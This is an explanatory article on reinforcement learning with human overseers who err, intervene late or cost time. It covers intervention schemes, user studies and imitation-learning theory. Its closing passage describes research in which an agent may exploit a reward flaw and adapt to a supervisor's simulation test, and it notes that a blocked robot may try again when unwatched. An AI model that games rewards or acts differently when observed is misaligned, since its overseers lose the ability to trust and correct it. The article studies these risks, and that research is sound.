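# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning with a fallible or costly overseer

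## How expert intervention works and what it usually assumes

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person takes part in the training. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) distinguishes three ways a person can take part: demonstrating the task, intervening when the agent is about to go wrong, and evaluating what it did.

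In expert intervention, an overseer watches a learning agent and takes control when it is about to make a mistake, as a driving instructor takes the wheel from a student. The agent changes its behavior afterwards. The overseer is a person or, in many experiments, a program. It is also called an expert, mentor, advisor or teacher.

### The parts of a learning agent

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm on tasks that included pushing a memory card into its slot on a motherboard. Too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted. At each step, the agent receives a state, made up of camera images and readings from the arm, and chooses an action, a small movement of the gripper. The reward is 1 when the card is fully inserted and 0 otherwise. The policy,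 here a neural network, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

A reward that comes only at the end gives little guidance about the movements before it, so the agent also learns from estimates of value. The value of a state or action is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards discounted slightly. If each step of waiting multiplies a reward by 0.99, a guaranteed reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.90. A network called the critic estimates these values. It is trained to bring its estimate for each action closer to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Over many updates, a success at the slot raises the estimated value of the movements that led to it, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimated values.

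### One cycle of an intervention scheme

In Luo and colleagues' system, the policy moves the arm while an operator watches with a hand on a 3D mouse. The operator can take control at any step, for a limited number of steps. The gate is the rule that decides who has control, which here is the operator's judgement. An intervention is a stretch in which the overseer takes control or blocks the agent's action, and a correction is the action the overseer supplies.

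The computer records the state, action, reward and next state for every step. The arm's own steps go into one store. Corrections go into that store and also into a second one, which starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the arm improves. While the arm runs, a learning process draws half of each training batch from each store, updates the critic and the policy, and sends the new policy back to the arm. Because the second store is small and supplies half of every batch, a corrected step usually enters training far more often than a step the arm took by itself. This extra weight speeds up learning from good corrections but applies equally to bad ones.

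A short formula describes who acts. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent's policy chooses action a in state s, h(a | s) for the same probability under the overseer, and g(s) for the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The executed policy b is then a mixture:

b(a | s) = g(s) · h(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) · π(a | s)

The overseer acts where g is 1 and the agent acts where it is 0; a value of 0.2 means the overseer acts one time in five. The training data come from b, so they depend on the overseer through both h, which determines what the corrections are, and g, which determines where they occur. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the human as this pair, but lets both h and g depend on the last several steps, not just the present state.

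### Four ways to share control

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) classifies expert intervention schemes by who starts the interaction. The algorithm can query the overseer for labels, the robot can request help, or the human can take over. Each approach trades off coverage of the possible states against safety and effort. In a fourth approach, which comes from research on safe exploration, the overseer only blocks dangerous actions.

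The oldest of the four methods addresses a weakness of plain demonstrations. A policy trained only on an expert's smooth runs makes a small mistake, lands in a state that no demonstration covered, and makes a larger one. To address this, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In each round, the agent acts, the overseer labels every visited state with the action they would have taken, and the agent trains a new policy on the labels from all rounds so far. Under suitable assumptions, the expected number of mistakes then grows linearly with the length of the task rather than quadratically. The gate is random, so the overseer's action takes effect with probability β regardless of the danger. β usually starts at 1 and shrinks over the rounds, but dropping it to 0 after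 the first round, so that the overseer only labels states from then on, often worked best.

Drivers give poor labels when their inputs take effect only now and then, according to Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) in *HG-DAgger*, because they perceive a lag in the controls and start to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger (short for "human-gated" DAgger), the agent drives until the human judges that it has left the safe region. The human then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the actions from these takeovers are added to the initial demonstrations in the dataset. In a simulated test, cars had to weave between parked vehicles. Training started with 10,000 demonstration labels and added about 2,000 in each further round. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose results became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent held control more of the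 time. The method requires somebody to watch all the time, and Kelly and colleagues note that it does not suit tasks in which a human cannot spot and respond to danger quickly.

When the agent requests takeovers, the overseer doesn't have to watch constantly. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, the agent calls for the overseer when a state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much the actions proposed by several trained copies of the policy disagree, and risk with a critic that estimates the chance of completing the task. Both tests are necessary because a familiar state can still require precision, as when a robot brings a spoon close to a person's mouth. The overseer chooses the share of steps at which the agent may request help, and the program sets its thresholds to match. The agent can still ask at the wrong times, even if the human makes no mistakes.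 In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show a driving simulation in which a fixed threshold on disagreement failed to trigger a request when the car in front turned suddenly. With a more practised agent, the same threshold triggered a request on a curve that the agent could already handle.

In a blocking scheme, the overseer can stop an agent's action before it takes effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A human inspected each proposed action and, if it was unacceptable, replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty instead of the ordinary reward. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) illustrate a variant with a grid in which some squares hold lava. An agent that tries to step into the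 lava stays where it is and receives a penalty of at least 200. It cannot tell from its data whether the human or the environment stopped it. The overseer needs to know which actions to rule out, but not how to do the task well.

### Two ways to learn from the record

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the overseer's actions. Each update makes the stored corrections more probable in the states where they occurred. DAgger, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger all work this way. The method needs no reward, which helps when nobody can specify what a good result is, but it treats every correction as right, regardless of the outcome. *RLIF* (2023) concludes that interactive imitation therefore depends on near-optimal interventions and offers no way to surpass the expert.

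The other way is reinforcement learning from a replay buffer. The critic can learn from an action no matter who chose it, because the buffer records what happened next. If a correction didn't help, later updates can lower its value and the policy can move away from it. In the memory-card task, Luo and colleagues reached a 100% success rate after an hour and a half of training, against 29% for an imitation baseline with a comparable amount of human data. Averaged over all their tasks, the success rates were 100% and 49.7%, and the reinforcement-learning policies finished in 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for the imitation baseline.

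These results depend on a reliable reward, which came from an image classifier with an accuracy above 95%. They also depend on how the operator intervenes. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly using long interventions to complete the task, because the critic then overestimates values and training can become unstable.

### Right, prompt and free

Most of these methods assume an overseer whose corrections are right, who acts the moment something goes wrong, and whose time is unlimited. Imitation relies on the first assumption because it trains the policy to copy the corrections. The second is common in the simulated overseers that researchers use to test their algorithms. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that these often react at once to a single bad action and then supply near-optimal corrections, and that recordings of real people contradict both behaviours. DAgger makes the third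 assumption; Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, describe it as querying "an always-available human". Ordinary users are even further from this ideal. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) reports that interactive imitation performs well only with consistent interventions, which one cannot expect from an average driver.

In one early exception, Abel and colleagues considered an overseer who knows the value of every action only to within an error β (not the β of DAgger). If this overseer blocks only actions that look more than 2β worse than the best-looking one, the truly best action always stays available, and every remaining action is at most 4β worse. With values between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.05, the agent can still choose an action 0.2 worse than the best. The guarantee covers each choice separately, so losses can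 add up over a long task.

Overseers fall short in four ways.

A **wrong correction** occurs when the overseer supplies an action that is worse than the best one, and possibly worse than what the agent was about to do. For example, an operator might take over at the slot and press the card in at an angle. In the mixture formula, this error is in h.

**Wrong timing** is a fault in g, where the overseer intervenes late, not at all, or without need. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot vehicle that drifts off its path. An overseer who takes over just before it hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. The paper gives three reasons people step in late: they are distracted, small errors become visible only as they build up, or they have come to trust the agent to recover. All three fit the paper's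 experiment with human experts supervising simulated cars, in which some did not react in time, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid and datasets of equal size, policies trained on prompt interventions earned an average reward of 4,165, against 3,343 for those trained on late ones. A needless intervention replaces an action that would have worked, so the agent doesn't find out that it would have.

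**Burden.** Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the overseer as B = C × (L + I), where C is the number of handovers, L the time lost in switching and I the average length of an intervention. If each switch loses 30 steps, ten interventions of 20 steps give a burden of 500 steps, while five interventions of 40 steps give 350 for the same amount of steering. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is large wherever the human decides when to intervene. Steering alone can take up much of the training. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, measured an average human intervention rate of 54% when they ran the system of Luo and colleagues on five robot tasks.

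**Delay** is the time between the overseer's decision to act, or the agent's request for help, and the moment the correction takes effect. In a late intervention, by contrast, the decision itself comes too late. With delay, the overseer can choose the right action at the right moment, but the state can change before the correction arrives. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that the human could keep up, which is not possible with a moving car.

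### Random and systematic error

Mistakes of every kind can be random or systematic. Random errors vary each time the same state comes up, so repeated answers average them out, while systematic errors recur in that state and remain even with more answers.

An overall error rate does not show whether an overseer's mistakes are random or systematic, and so whether repeating a question will help. Suppose two overseers each choose between two actions and are wrong 30% of the time. The first errs at random in every state, so an agent that asks eleven times and follows the majority will be right about 92% of the time, provided the answers are independent. The second has a fixed misconception about 30% of the states and answers correctly in the others, so asking eleven times produces the same errors as asking once.

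The same holds for continuous corrections. Suppose an angled camera causes an operator to aim, on average, 1 mm to the left of the slot, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The average of n independent corrections then has an expected squared error of 1 + 4/n square millimetres, which is 5 for one correction and 1.25 for sixteen, and never falls below 1. A robot seldom meets exactly the same state twice, so in practice its network averages corrections from similar states, and an error that recurs across all of them remains.

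Variation in an expert's responses is not necessarily error. The thesis *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) observes that human demonstrators act on memory as well as on the present state. They may therefore respond differently when the same state returns. They may also know two good solutions. Teegavarapu and colleagues mention grasping an object from the left or from the right, and the average of two good grasps can be a bad one. The overseer may also see more than the agent. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian outside the camera's view, the action is correct but looks like noise in the agent's data.

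## What human overseers get wrong when they are measured

Researchers can only judge a correction wrong or late if they know what would have been better. Teegavarapu and colleagues ran their user study in simulation to get this reference. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely supervised a simulated arm on three object-handling tasks. The arm learned throughout using Luo and colleagues' method, while the participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs, one for each person on each task, yielded about 200,000 transitions (recorded steps), about 40,000 of them from takeovers.

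For each task, the researchers also trained a strong reference policy and a critic that assigns a value V\*(s) to each state s. A rising value means progress. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state 22 steps from success has a value of about 0.80, and a state 44 steps away has a value of about 0.64. Every comparison with the reference is subject to the critic's errors.

### When people step in

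For all eight people, the value had levelled off or fallen in the steps before a takeover. Unlike many simulated overseers, the participants did not react to single bad actions. The robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best action in the same state, where people intervened and where they did not.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this finding into a model of the gate:

g = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ

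g = β otherwise

Here s_t is the present state, s_{t−k} is the state k steps earlier, and g is the probability that the overseer takes control. The difference between the two values is the progress over the last k steps, and δ is the threshold below which progress counts as stalled. The overseer intervenes with probability α after a stall and β at other times. Neither probability is 0 or 1, because people overlook some stalls and sometimes intervene without one. A single fit to all participants and tasks gave k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377.

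The fitted threshold is negative (−0.158), so the rule covers fewer cases than the finding. A robot that makes no progress scores 0, which is above the threshold, so the model does not count it as stalled. The score falls below the threshold if the robot goes from 22 steps away from success to 44 within nine steps, as might happen when it drops an object.

On held-out data, the progress rule predicted 61% of the interventions, against 45% for a rule based on the latest action. Of the moments the progress rule flagged, 17.5% were real interventions, compared with 11.4% for the action rule and 8.4% for random guesses made as often as humans intervened. Recent progress is the better predictor, but it leaves much of the human decision unexplained. The participants took over when they judged that the arm was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had briefed them in those terms,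 the briefing would account for part of the result.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. When asked why they had intervened, novices mentioned that the robot had stopped, was stuck against a wall or had returned to areas it had already explored.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 7,435 episodes in which 120 people supervised a physical robot arm placing shapes into holes. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion predicted when people would correct it better than a model that used only the efficiency of its path. The researchers conclude that people consider the arm's earlier motion as well as its present state when deciding whether to intervene. However, both models received the whole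 trajectory, so the comparison is stronger evidence that people use several cues than that they use history. Most predictions improved when distance to the goal was removed from the features. People may judge progress by whether the motion looks direct and purposeful rather than by the distance remaining.

### Missed and needless interventions

An overseer's mistakes also depend on how good the robot is. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised a real robot arm through 64 placements. The participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a script. Without correction, it would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half of the participants and 75% for the other half.

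| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Missed failures per session of 64 trials | about 5 | fewer than 1 |
| Needless corrections per session of 64 trials | fewer than 1 | about 5 |

The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust a strong robot and let its failures pass. They suggest that people hold a strong robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. People also corrected the strong robot sooner. When it took the ordinary, efficient route, they corrected it with about 14% of its path remaining, compared with less than 5% for the weak robot.

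This result conflicts with an assumption in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which raised the overseer's target tolerance for error as the policy improved, to reflect growing trust. Neither study settles the matter, because the scripted robots never improved during a session. If the pattern also holds for a robot that improves, its overseer's errors will mostly be missed failures early in training and interruptions of good behaviour later.

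Stepping in late can be the right choice. In the tunnel study, each participant could send the robot one new destination per scenario, and the researchers then simulated what happened next. Novices intervened earlier than the others, but the robot did not explore a significantly larger area with their help than it did alone. Intermediate and experienced users waited longer and improved on the robot's own performance. One experienced user said they had given the robot time to explore first. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better without human help.

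Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. On average, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, intermediate users at 4.2 and experienced users at 6.8. These averages are rough because only five participants were experienced and only 19 of the 27 answered the confidence question.

### What the corrections are worth

Teegavarapu and colleagues graded corrections by dividing the number of steps to success after the chosen action by the number after the best action in the same state. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Corrections averaged 3.16, and human demonstrations averaged 1.91.

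These scores depend on how many steps remain, so they do not mean that people took three times as long as necessary. An action that adds four steps scores 1.2 when the best action leaves 20 steps to go, but 3 when the best action leaves only two. Corrections also begin in states that the robot's own actions led to, which may be harder to recover from than the states in a demonstration.

A second measure covered each takeover from start to finish. In 83% of takeovers, the arm approached success more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% it ended up further from success than it began. The corrections still helped on balance, with the human's action better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

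Some of the loss comes at the start of a takeover. *ROVE* (2026) reports on a humanoid robot that operators controlled through motion capture and a virtual-reality headset. Even highly skilled operators hesitated, pulled a hand back or needed time to adapt to the robot's posture before they made progress. When the researchers moved a training penalty from the end of this phase to the start of the takeover, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. This is weak evidence, because with 20 trials per policy the difference is only three trials.

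Skill affects the later steps too. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to complete the Push-T task, and an unskilled one needed 125. The comparison involved one operator of each kind.

The third finding of Teegavarapu and colleagues is that, in states where people had intervened, the arm's final policy preferred different actions from the human ones, and the reference critic rated the policy's actions at least as highly. Since both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, the researchers attribute the gap in ratings to strategy, with people correcting towards one way of doing the task and the arm ending up with another. The ratings alone cannot establish this. A policy that used the human's strategy a little more efficiently would produce the same gap, and a critic trained by reinforcement learning may favour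 the behaviour of policies trained in the same way. The researchers' own algorithm, Q-OIL, treats corrections mainly as hints about where to explore.

### Consistency, reaction time and fatigue

Live sessions cannot show how consistent an overseer is, because the same situation rarely comes up twice. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks and had two operators watch each video five times, marking when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames (0.7 to 1.7 seconds) and 13% by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

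The video is identical each time, so this spread is random error in the gate. The study measured agreement, not correctness, so an operator who always marked the moment two seconds too late would have looked perfectly consistent. Marking a video also differs from supervising a robot, because nothing is at stake and the operator knows how the video ends by the fifth viewing.

The largest body of evidence on reaction times comes from drivers taking over from automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases with a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another set of 1,143 cases, reported by four car manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. The review finds no consensus on a takeover time for all situations, because the time varies with the driver's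 age, the traffic, the urgency and whatever else the driver is doing. A robot that chooses ten actions a second would take about 27 in 2.72 seconds.

Direct evidence on fatigue is scarce. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two halves of sessions of up to an hour and found that people missed more corrections in the first half. Practice seems to have outweighed tiredness over that period, but the result is weak evidence about a full working day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates fatigue with a curve in which performance rises as the person warms up and then declines. The curve's shape draws on psychological research, but it was not measured on overseers in the experiments.

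Some studies measure workload instead. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), people intervened in 25% of steps under continuous guidance of a simulated car and 14.9% under intermittent guidance. In a survey, participants favoured the intermittent mode on workload.

### Do simulated overseers behave like people?

Researchers test most algorithms in this field with a simulated overseer long before they test them with a person. Testing several algorithms, each with different settings and random starting points, can take hundreds of training runs, and few laboratories can provide human overseers for all of them. A simulated overseer's behavior is also repeatable, whereas a person gets better at the job with practice.

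Testing with a simulated overseer that behaves too little like a person can favour the wrong algorithm. In the simulations of Teegavarapu and colleagues, HG-DAgger benefited from an overseer that reacted to single bad actions, while Luo and colleagues' method did better with one that intervened at random. HG-DAgger was competitive with the reinforcement-learning methods when the overseer's corrections were perfect, but became less so as the corrections got worse.

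To find out which simulated overseer ranks algorithms as human overseers do, the researchers had four people supervise six algorithms on two of the simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total, and ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated overseers: the progress-based one, one that reacted to bad actions, and one that intervened at random times but as often as the people did. The progress-based overseer's corrections came from a partly trained policy that succeeded about 50% to 70% of the time. Its ranking matched the human ranking exactly (a Spearman rank correlation of 1.0), while the other two overseers' rankings matched it less closely.

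Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly, and luck is an unlikely explanation. But the correlation is a coarse measure, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1.0 to 0.94. Each algorithm's position rests on eight human runs, and two of the six, RLIF and Luo and colleagues' method, failed to learn in the time allowed, so their order could easily have been reversed. Three of the others are closely related: Q-OIL and two versions of it with a component removed. The two tasks were also among the three used to fit the timing model.

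A rank correlation also does not measure the size of the differences, so the simulated success rates could be far from the human ones even if the correlation were perfect. The test supports using the progress-based overseer to pick promising algorithms for similar tabletop tasks, but it does not show that the overseer can predict how well those algorithms will do, or that the ranking would hold with other people.

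Another way to simulate an overseer is to fit a model of when people intervene. *MILE* (2025) did this and checked the model with ten participants on a real robot. The model's predictions were better than those of a neural network trained on earlier rounds. They were also better than a baseline that always predicted no intervention, but that baseline was easy to beat because people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' simulated overseer adds up the robot's errors over a window of recent steps and takes over when the total passes a threshold. A higher threshold represents a more distracted person. Like the progress-based model, this overseer has a memory, but the researchers assumed its form rather than fitting it to human data.

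In Zhang and colleagues' simulated benchmark, a person decides when to intervene and a trained program supplies the correction. The benchmark therefore includes human variation in timing but not human errors in steering.

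## How an overseer's errors enter the learned policy

An overseer's mistakes enter the policy in two ways. In imitation learning, the agent copies them. In reinforcement learning, the overseer's action replaces the agent's, and the effect depends on whether the update attributes the result to the agent's action or the overseer's.

### How small copying errors add up

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. An agent trained only on demonstrations departs from the overseer's choice with probability ε at each step, as long as it is still in states the overseer visits. A first departure at step t can take it somewhere no demonstration covered. In the worst case, it then pays the full cost of 1 on that step and every later one. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

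ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the loss is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. If ε is only an average over the steps, the departures may all occur at the start, where each adds the most loss. The general bound is therefore T²ε, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010).

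DAgger, in which the overseer labels the states the agent reaches by itself, has a better bound. Ross and colleagues prove it by comparing a series of runs. The overseer makes all T choices in the first run, and in each later run the agent makes one more of the early choices, until it makes them all. Each run therefore changes one action from the run before, in a state the agent reached by itself. The cost changes only if the agent and the overseer disagree in that state, which happens with probability ε. It then rises by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add to the overseer's cost of finishing the run. Over all T changes, the cost rises by at most uTε.

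With u = 3 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200. The improvement depends on u, which is small if the overseer can recover from a wrong action within a few steps. If one wrong action ruins the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. The two values of ε also differ, because DAgger's is the error rate in the states the agent visits, which may be harder to label and learn than the states the overseer visits.

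More recent theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied agents that learn from demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the overseer's action a low probability. They compared whole runs instead of adding up errors step by step, and found that the loss relative to the overseer is at most of the order of

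R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward in a run, |Π| the number of policies the learner chooses from, and n the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear, although R can grow with it. The result requires an overseer who always acts the same way in the same state, and a learner that can represent the overseer's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, labelling the agent's own states brings no general saving in the number of runs, though Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, show that it can when the cost is counted per labelled state.

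All of these bounds measure the agent against the overseer. The agent's loss against the best possible policy has two parts:

loss against the best policy = overseer's loss against the best policy + agent's loss against the overseer

The bounds limit only the second part. Foster and colleagues state that their expert "is not assumed to be optimal", so their guarantee also holds for a bad one. If an overseer fails in 30% of runs, an agent that copies it perfectly also fails in 30%. A small u isn't evidence of a good overseer either. If the overseer would fail from every state, one more wrong action makes no difference, so u is 0.

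### When more labels help

Suppose the same overseer, who errs at random 30% of the time, now chooses between left and right, and right is the correct choice. With 15 independent labels, the majority is correct about 95% of the time.

The agent gets this benefit only if it follows the majority of the labels. The logarithmic loss trains a policy to match the frequencies in its data, so with many labels the policy gives "right" a probability of about 0.7. An agent that samples its actions from this policy is wrong about 30% of the time, however many labels it has. An agent that always takes the more likely action is wrong only when the majority is. Over 20 such decisions, with separate labels for each, the first agent makes no mistakes in fewer than 0.1% of runs and the second in about 36%.

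If the error is systematic, all 15 labels are "left", and both agents learn to go left. The training loss does not reveal the mistake. It can fall to zero when the labels are unanimous, but not below about 0.61 when they split 70 to 30. A policy that has learned a consistent mistake can therefore reach a lower loss than one that has learned from an overseer who is usually right.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, extended the analysis of random error to whole tasks. Their overseer has a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from a noise distribution instead. The agent has to match the good policy without the noise. If the agent learns only from the overseer's own runs, and the overseer makes roughly one or more mistakes per run, the number of runs the agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. This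 is because a mistake in a demonstration also changes every state that follows. With η = 0.1 and 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the demonstrations contain no mistake, so the later part of a clean run rarely appears in the data.

A wrong label on a state the agent reached by itself does not alter the agent's path. In this setting, the number of rounds needed grows only as the square of the task's length. Interaction therefore has a large advantage with a noisy overseer, even though Foster and colleagues found no general advantage with a consistent one. In one experiment, a model learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher with a 20% random error rate. The interactive method did far better than learning from the teacher's recorded answers.

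The square-of-length result assumes that the learner knows η and the noise distribution. Sriraman and colleagues drop this assumption when the good policy always takes the same action in a given state. The right answer must then remain more likely than any single wrong one despite the noise, a condition that a systematic error breaks.

### When the overseer sees more than the agent

An overseer can also mislead the agent without making a mistake. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it but needs a code, which the agent can find only by trial and error. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen anew each episode, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two each carry a penalty of 2. The overseer knows which door has the reward of 2 and always opens it.

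The agent cannot see what the overseer sees. In its data, the overseer opens each of the three free doors a third of the time, so the agent learns to pick one at random and earns an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. The best policy for an agent that lacks the overseer's information is to enter the code and earn 1, but no demonstration shows this.

Weihs and colleagues use "imitation gap" for the difference between the overseer's policy and the policy the agent learns. They prove that an agent trained by imitation learns the overseer's average behaviour across situations that look the same to the agent. More labels only make the estimate of this average more precise.

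Averaging the overseer's actions can produce a poor policy even when any consistent choice would work. In a second example, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and only the overseer can see which. A sensible agent would pick a direction and turn round if it found nothing. The imitator goes left or right with equal probability at every step until it sees an end. If the ends are 20 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, the imitator takes 361 steps on average to see an end, while an agent that keeps to one direction takes 19.

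The method that Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, decides state by state whether to imitate. A second network, the auxiliary actor, learns purely by imitation from what the agent can observe. The main policy then trains on a weighted loss:

loss = w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement-learning loss), with w = exp(−c · d)

Here d is the distance between the overseer's action probabilities and those of the auxiliary actor, and c is a positive constant. Where the auxiliary actor can reproduce the overseer's choice, d is small, w is close to 1 and the agent imitates. Where it can't, the agent learns mainly from reward. If the overseer's choice is deterministic, the distance used in the experiments makes w equal to the probability that the auxiliary actor gives that choice, raised to the power c. With c = 4, a probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.81, and the one-in-three guess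 at the doors gives 0.01.

ADVISOR did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, or the two in sequence across tasks that included grid worlds and navigation in simulated homes. It also worked with partly corrupted supervision. However, the weight w measures how predictable the overseer is, not whether the overseer is right. If an overseer always makes the same mistake in a state the agent can recognise, the auxiliary actor soon predicts it, w rises towards 1, and the agent copies the mistake.

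Because of the imitation gap, the best overseer is not always the best one to copy. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained simulated walkers to imitate an expert program that knew the exact state of the body, while the walkers had only a short history of observations. Imitation became less competitive with reinforcement learning as the researchers added random noise to the motors. Training the expert with extra motor noise could improve the agents that copied it. The researchers link this improvement to smoother experts, whose actions vary less between similar states, so an agent unsure of the exact state loses less by guessing.

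### Which action gets the credit

When an overseer overrides an agent, the learning update can credit either the action the agent proposed or the action that was executed. The reward and the next state result from the executed action. Suppose a robot proposes to turn left, which would earn 1, and the overseer mistakenly turns it right, which earns 0. If the update credits the proposed action, the estimated value of turning left falls towards 0, and the robot learns to avoid a good action. If it credits the executed action, the estimated value of turning right falls towards 0, which is accurate, and the estimate for turning left does not change.

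Crediting the agent's proposed action also does harm when the overseer is right to override it, because the bad action is then rewarded for the result of the overseer's correction. However, the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning (2022)* notes that on-policy algorithms, which learn from actions drawn from the current policy, should benefit from updates on the proposed action. Updates on the executed action suit off-policy algorithms, which can learn from anyone's actions.

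*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a general model of overrides. An ordinary decision problem specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and how each action changes the state. The modified-action model adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. The mixture of overseer and agent described earlier is one such function. The model also covers overseers who evaluate the whole policy, for instance by testing the agent in a simulator before letting it act.

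The three value-learning algorithms they compare all credit the executed action. Each moves the value of that action towards

reward + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount, s′ is the next state, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ there. They differ in the choice of a′. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. Virtual SARSA draws a′ from the agent's own policy, ignoring any override, and empirical SARSA uses the action that actually takes effect. Policy search, the fourth method, estimates no values for single actions. It tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most.

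A mistaken override shows why this matters. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge for a reward of 1 or take a long road for 0.6. The overseer wrongly believes the bridge is unsafe and turns the robot back nine times out of ten, which ends the run with a reward of 0. Without discounting, the four methods end up as follows:

| Method | Estimated value of heading for the bridge | Route learned | Average reward with the overseer | Reward once the overseer has gone |
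|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | Bridge | 0.1 | 1 |
| Virtual SARSA | 1 | Bridge | 0.1 | 1 |
| Empirical SARSA | 0.1 | Long road | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Policy search | 0.1 | Long road | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Q-learning and virtual SARSA learn the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Agents using them keep heading for the bridge and the overseer keeps turning them back, but the overseer's error does not affect the final policy. The other two methods adapt to the error, so their agents earn more while supervised but still take the detour after supervision ends.

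Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA reach this result for tables of values if every action repeatedly takes effect in every state. An overseer who blocks every crossing violates this condition. The robot never observes what lies beyond the bridge, so its estimate stays at its initial value. If the bridge really is broken and the overseer is right to stop every attempt, the same gap in the data is dangerous, because the robot has no evidence that crossing is a disaster and may try again when nobody is watching.

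An agent can also adapt to an overseer by evading it. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In either setting, it could complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward to earn 1 more. Whenever the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first tested its policy in simulation and, if it cheated there, aborted the real task with a penalty of 3.

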